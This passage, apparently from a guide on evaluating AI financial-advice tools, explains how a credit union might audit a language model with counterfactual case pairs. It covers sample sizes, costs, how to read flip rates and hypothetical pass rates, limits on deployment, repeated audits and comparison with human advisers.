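The 196 pairs have to be independent, so each needs its own original case. Making four edits to each of 49 cases would take less work, but a model that misreads one member's message is likely to fail several of the pairs based on it. If the results for two pairs from the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.9, to about 373. Sending the same pair repeatedly gives a better estimate of the model's behaviour on that pair but no information about its behaviour with other members.

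### Running the audit

The testers prepare four versions of each of the 196 cases: the original, one with a decisive fact changed, one with an irrelevant detail changed, and a paraphrase as a control. They divide the cases equally among the four decisive facts, which gives 49 pairs of original and changed cases for each fact. They send every version three times to measure random variation, making 2,352 requests in all. The test has to use the complete product, with the same instructions, search tools and settings that members will get. The credit union should set its pass marks before anyone sees the results, so that nobody adjusts them to fit.

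These pairs can miss problems with facts that nobody thought to edit. The testers therefore send the model another 1,000 invented profiles in which all the facts vary, and use a measure such as feature concentration to see whether the advice depends on too few facts. They also read the recommendations for profiles with risky combinations, such as an aggressive attitude and unstable income.

Finally, they take 200 returning members who have answered the risk question twice and request advice based on each answer. Bakshi and colleagues recommend reporting both the swing and its ratio to the spread of advice across clients. The average swing can hide large individual changes. In their study, the recommended stock share moved by 20 points or more for 23% to 35% of households, depending on the model.

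The whole audit takes 3,752 requests. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks, so at the same price per request the credit union would pay about $8. Longer conversations would cost more, but the experts' time would still be the main expense.

### Reading the results

Suppose the recommendation changes in 4% of comparisons when testers repeat the same prompt, 6% when they paraphrase it and 15% when they change an irrelevant detail. The last rate is well above the other two, so the model is responding to some of the irrelevant details, and the testers should find out which ones. They use pair scoring for the decisive facts.

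| Decisive fact | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Needs the money within a year | 47 of 49 (96%) |
| Has lost their job and is living on savings | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| Has no other emergency savings | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Will not accept any loss | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| All four | 164 of 196 (84%) |

The model scored 84% overall but only 53% for members who have lost their jobs, which is a serious failure. The 53% is based on only 49 pairs, so its margin of error is about 14 points, but even a score of about 67% would be far below the other three results.

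The testers should also compare user groups, such as younger and older members, or people who know more and less about investing. They should treat results from small groups with caution. If only 40 of the pairs with an irrelevant detail come from members under 30, the margin of error on a 15% flip rate is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 196 such pairs per group.

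Rare but dangerous errors are even harder to rule out. If the model makes no such error in 196 independent cases, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would be 150 people among 10,000 members a year.

### Deciding what the model may do

The credit union can address the failure without rejecting the model altogether. Suppose that in 22 of the 23 failed job-loss pairs, the model recommended too much in stocks to the member who had lost their job. That is 45% of the 49 cases. If 400 of the 10,000 members who use the service each year have lost their jobs, about 180 of them would get bad advice.

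Referring all 400 to human advisers would avoid those errors if the advisers have time and give better advice. The software should identify these members with a fixed question about employment before the chat begins, because the test has already shown that the model can't be relied on to act on the answer. Having staff approve the model's draft would be less reliable because of automation bias. Staff who do review drafts should form their own view of the case before seeing the draft.

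Other members will leave out a fact that the advice depends on. ESMA's suitability guidelines tell firms to explain to clients that they cannot advise without the necessary information. The credit union can delete the timeline from some test cases and check whether the model asks for it. It should also check that the model doesn't ask for a timeline the member has already given, since people may abandon a service that keeps asking unnecessary questions. Asking can also help when a returning member's answer conflicts with an earlier one, as the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues showed.

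If the model's advice did not account for several decisive facts, the credit union could restrict the model to collecting information for a human adviser or explaining how the portfolios differ. It would need to test that restriction separately, because members will still ask which portfolio to choose. The credit union should not deploy the model as an adviser if its failures follow no pattern that software or staff could recognise in time, or if a single error could do severe, irreversible harm and nobody is available to catch it.

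A better prompt might fix the job-loss failure, but the credit union would have to confirm this with new cases, because the old ones are no longer a fair test if someone has adjusted the prompt until the model passes them.

### Why the audit has to be repeated

An audit applies to one combination of model, prompt and tools, and the effect of changing any of them is hard to predict. For example, Bakshi and colleagues tested a warning about noisy risk answers, and it had much less effect on GPT-6.1 Sol than on the other models. A company could not have assumed that a result from one model would hold for another.

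A new model can also have the same overall score as the old one but give bad advice to different people. Suppose both models pass 164 of the 196 pairs, but the new one fails 12 that the old one passed and passes 12 that the old one failed. The credit union would see no change in the total, although some kinds of member would now get worse advice. It should compare the two models pair by pair and look for a pattern in the new failures.

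In its statement on AI, ESMA expects firms to record modifications to their systems and to respond when a system's output changes. Some changes may come from the model's provider rather than the firm. The credit union should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and regularly rerun a small set of cases to detect unannounced changes.

ESMA also expects firms to check advice after clients receive it and to record complaints. Complaints alone will miss many errors, because clients often can't tell that advice was unsuitable. The credit union could contact a sample of members a year later and ask whether they had to sell investments at a loss to cover their expenses.

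### Comparing the model with the alternatives

A flawed model may still be better than the advice people would otherwise get. Many people can't afford a financial adviser, and human advisers often do little to tailor their recommendations to each client. Rejecting a model because it sometimes fails could leave people with a worse adviser or none at all.

The credit union can test this argument by giving its own staff the same 196 pairs. If the staff passed 75%, the model's 84% would be an improvement overall. But if they also passed 80% of the job-loss pairs, members who had lost their jobs would do worse with the model. The credit union could then have staff advise these members and use the model for most others.

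Without the model, members who would never see an adviser would decide alone or do nothing, and doing nothing often means leaving the money in a savings account. That is a costly mistake for someone who won't need the money for 25 years, but about right for someone who has just lost their job. A model that tells the person who lost their job to put 80% in stocks is worse than no adviser, even if it helps most other people.

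A randomised trial would be better evidence than any comparison of recommendations. The credit union could offer the model to some members and the usual service to others, then compare their savings and whether they had enough cash when they needed it. The trial would have to include enough members who lost their jobs to analyse them separately, since members who are well served by the default would dominate the average.
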